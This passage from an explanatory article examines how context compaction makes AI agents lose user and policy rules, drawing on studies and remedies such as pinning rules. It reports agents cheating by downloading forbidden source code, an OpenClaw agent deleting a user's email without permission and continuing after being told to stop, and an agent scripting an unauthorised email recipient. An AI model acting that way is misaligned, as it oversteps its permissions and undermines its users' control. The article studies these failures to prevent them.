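Repeated compaction makes the loss worse, because each new summary is based partly on the last one. Salle and colleagues had agents rebuild existing programs from scratch under three rules: no copying of the original, no internet access, and an original design. The request for a summary explicitly asked for constraints that should persist, but on average the first summary omitted about one of the three rules and the tenth about two. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 rules per summary, and Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51.

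These losses hardly showed in the agents' task scores. For the two models with million-token windows that compacted often enough to test, compacting earlier or later made little difference to the scores. The agents could reread their files to find out what they had done, but the rules existed only in the context.

### Whether a lost rule leads to a violation

Some agents in the program-building tests cheated, for instance by downloading the original source code. Salle and colleagues write in the body of the paper that the cheating began before the first compaction, which would mean lost rules didn't start it. Their detailed counts support this for only one model. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 dishonest runs, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex did so in only 1 of their combined 21. In 15 of those 21 runs, the first violation followed a summary that had omitted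 the rule.

Even that timing doesn't establish a cause, because the GPT models omitted most of the rules at almost every compaction. A better comparison is between the stretches after summaries that omitted a rule and those after summaries that kept it. Agents broke the rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6 percent) when it was omitted and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3 percent) when it was kept. In the real coding sessions, agents violated 7 of 24 omitted constraints that became relevant again (29 percent) and 26 of 137 that the summary had kept (19 percent). Violations were more common after omission in both comparisons, but both differences are small enough to be chance.

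Chen found a much larger effect because every episode ended with a request to do what the rule forbade, whereas in Salle's runs long stretches passed with no occasion to break a particular rule.

### An inbox and an interrupted task

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The agent started deleting email anyway. Yue explained in a post reproduced by Simon Willison that the same instruction had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost the instruction.

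The explanation is plausible because the instruction was an early user message about conduct, but it rests on Yue's own account, as the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* makes clear. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes a later post in which Yue had still not worked out the whole cause. Yue had tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from the agent's files, but might have missed one.

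The agent also carried on after Yue told it several times to stop. Those messages came after the original compaction, so it can't have deleted them. Either they didn't reach the model in time or something outweighed them.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b and a mailbox of 460 messages. They let the agent read until its context passed 100,000 tokens, compacted it with OpenClaw's request and told the agent to keep going, without giving permission to delete anything. They ran five continuations from each of 20 summaries. The agent had deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted email in 30 of the 100 continuations.

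Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the instruction, although the summary request included a heading for constraints. The agent deleted email in 2 of the 25 continuations (8 percent) from summaries that kept the instruction and in 28 of the 75 (37 percent) from summaries that left it out.

Repeating the instruction just after compaction lowered the number of continuations with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of those 13, the agent asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step. The summaries may have misstated the task as well as omitted the rule. At least one changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so a restored instruction also has to counteract that description.

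A second incident involved a context reset, which can discard the conversation without leaving a summary. Zava (2026), in *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, quotes an OpenAI report dated October 17, 2026. After a mid-task reset, one of OpenAI's agents took up an unrelated, malicious email task and wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message, but never ran them. The quoted report doesn't identify the source of the new task, so the case is better evidence of how far an agent can stray once it loses its assignment than of what happens when it loses a rule.

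### Pinning a rule outside the summary

Chen proposes pinning, in which the harness copies each rule into a protected store, inserts it word for word after every compaction, and checks that it is there. Pinning reduced violations to zero in all seven models and added about 47 tokens, less than half a percent of a 10,000-token context. It worked equally well when Chen pinned the relevant rule among 15 others.

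Pinning didn't make the agents refuse legitimate work. With a pinned rule, three models completed 99 percent of permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague, compared with 90 percent when the rule was in the uncompacted context. Chen suggests that an explicit pinned rule makes it easier to tell permitted actions from forbidden ones. Pinning also places the rule in a much shorter context, so it may keep the rule's influence from weakening as well as prevent its deletion.

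The harness has to identify what to pin, which is easy for a written policy and harder for a remark in a conversation. Wang and colleagues had a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90 to 95 percent of the planted constraints, and adding it to the summary raised compliance from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent. But the model read only the user's messages, so it would miss a rule in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool.

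A pinned rule can also become outdated. Zhu and Yuan's models usually enforced the old version of a rule when a reminder still contained it, and a pinned rule is a permanent reminder. If the company starts allowing email to its lawyers, somebody has to change the pinned text.

A simpler remedy is to keep the oldest part of the conversation and cut from the middle. In Chen's comparison of compaction methods, this led to no violations, while keeping only the most recent turns led to a 38 percent violation rate. But cutting from the middle protects only rules that arrive at the very beginning.

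### No inactive copy to revive

When a rule leaves a person's focus of attention, it remains in long-term memory, and a suitable cue can bring it back. After compaction, the email agent has no such copy, because its weights never contained the company's rule and the harness has removed the text that did. A reminder to check the recipient might lead the agent to discover that Maria Ortiz works elsewhere, but the agent would have no reason to see that as a problem. It could neither follow the rule nor state it when asked directly about outside addresses.

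Some harnesses save the old transcript so the agent can search it. Salle and colleagues tested a version that wrote the full history to a file and gave the file's location in the summary. Task scores didn't improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. The researchers didn't test whether the file helped agents recover lost rules.

An agent that has lost the email rule may well not open the transcript to look for it. A related request can remind a person of a rule without any decision to search for it, but an agent has to choose to open a file. The summary looks complete and the request looks ordinary, so nothing prompts the agent to look. A summary that said "check the sending policy before emailing anyone" would be much more useful than one that only gave the transcript's location.

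An agent that looks for the original text may also fail to find it. *The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a story of more than 6,000 messages written with Claude models. After earlier compactions, the app had told the model where to find the full transcript. After one in late September, Claude Opus 5.5 could no longer remember recent scenes and guessed one of them wrongly. It tried two ways to find the older text, but both failed, and the user had to retell the events. This is one person's experience with a story, but an agent searching for a lost rule could have the same problem.

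Claude Code's rules for particular folders work more like human retrieval by cue. Compaction removes them from the context, but the originals stay on disk, and the harness loads them whenever the agent opens a matching file. A lost rule should therefore return the next time the agent opens such a file, even if the agent doesn't remember that the rule exists. A harness could do the same with the email rule by holding each outgoing message and showing the agent the rule before the agent confirms the recipient.
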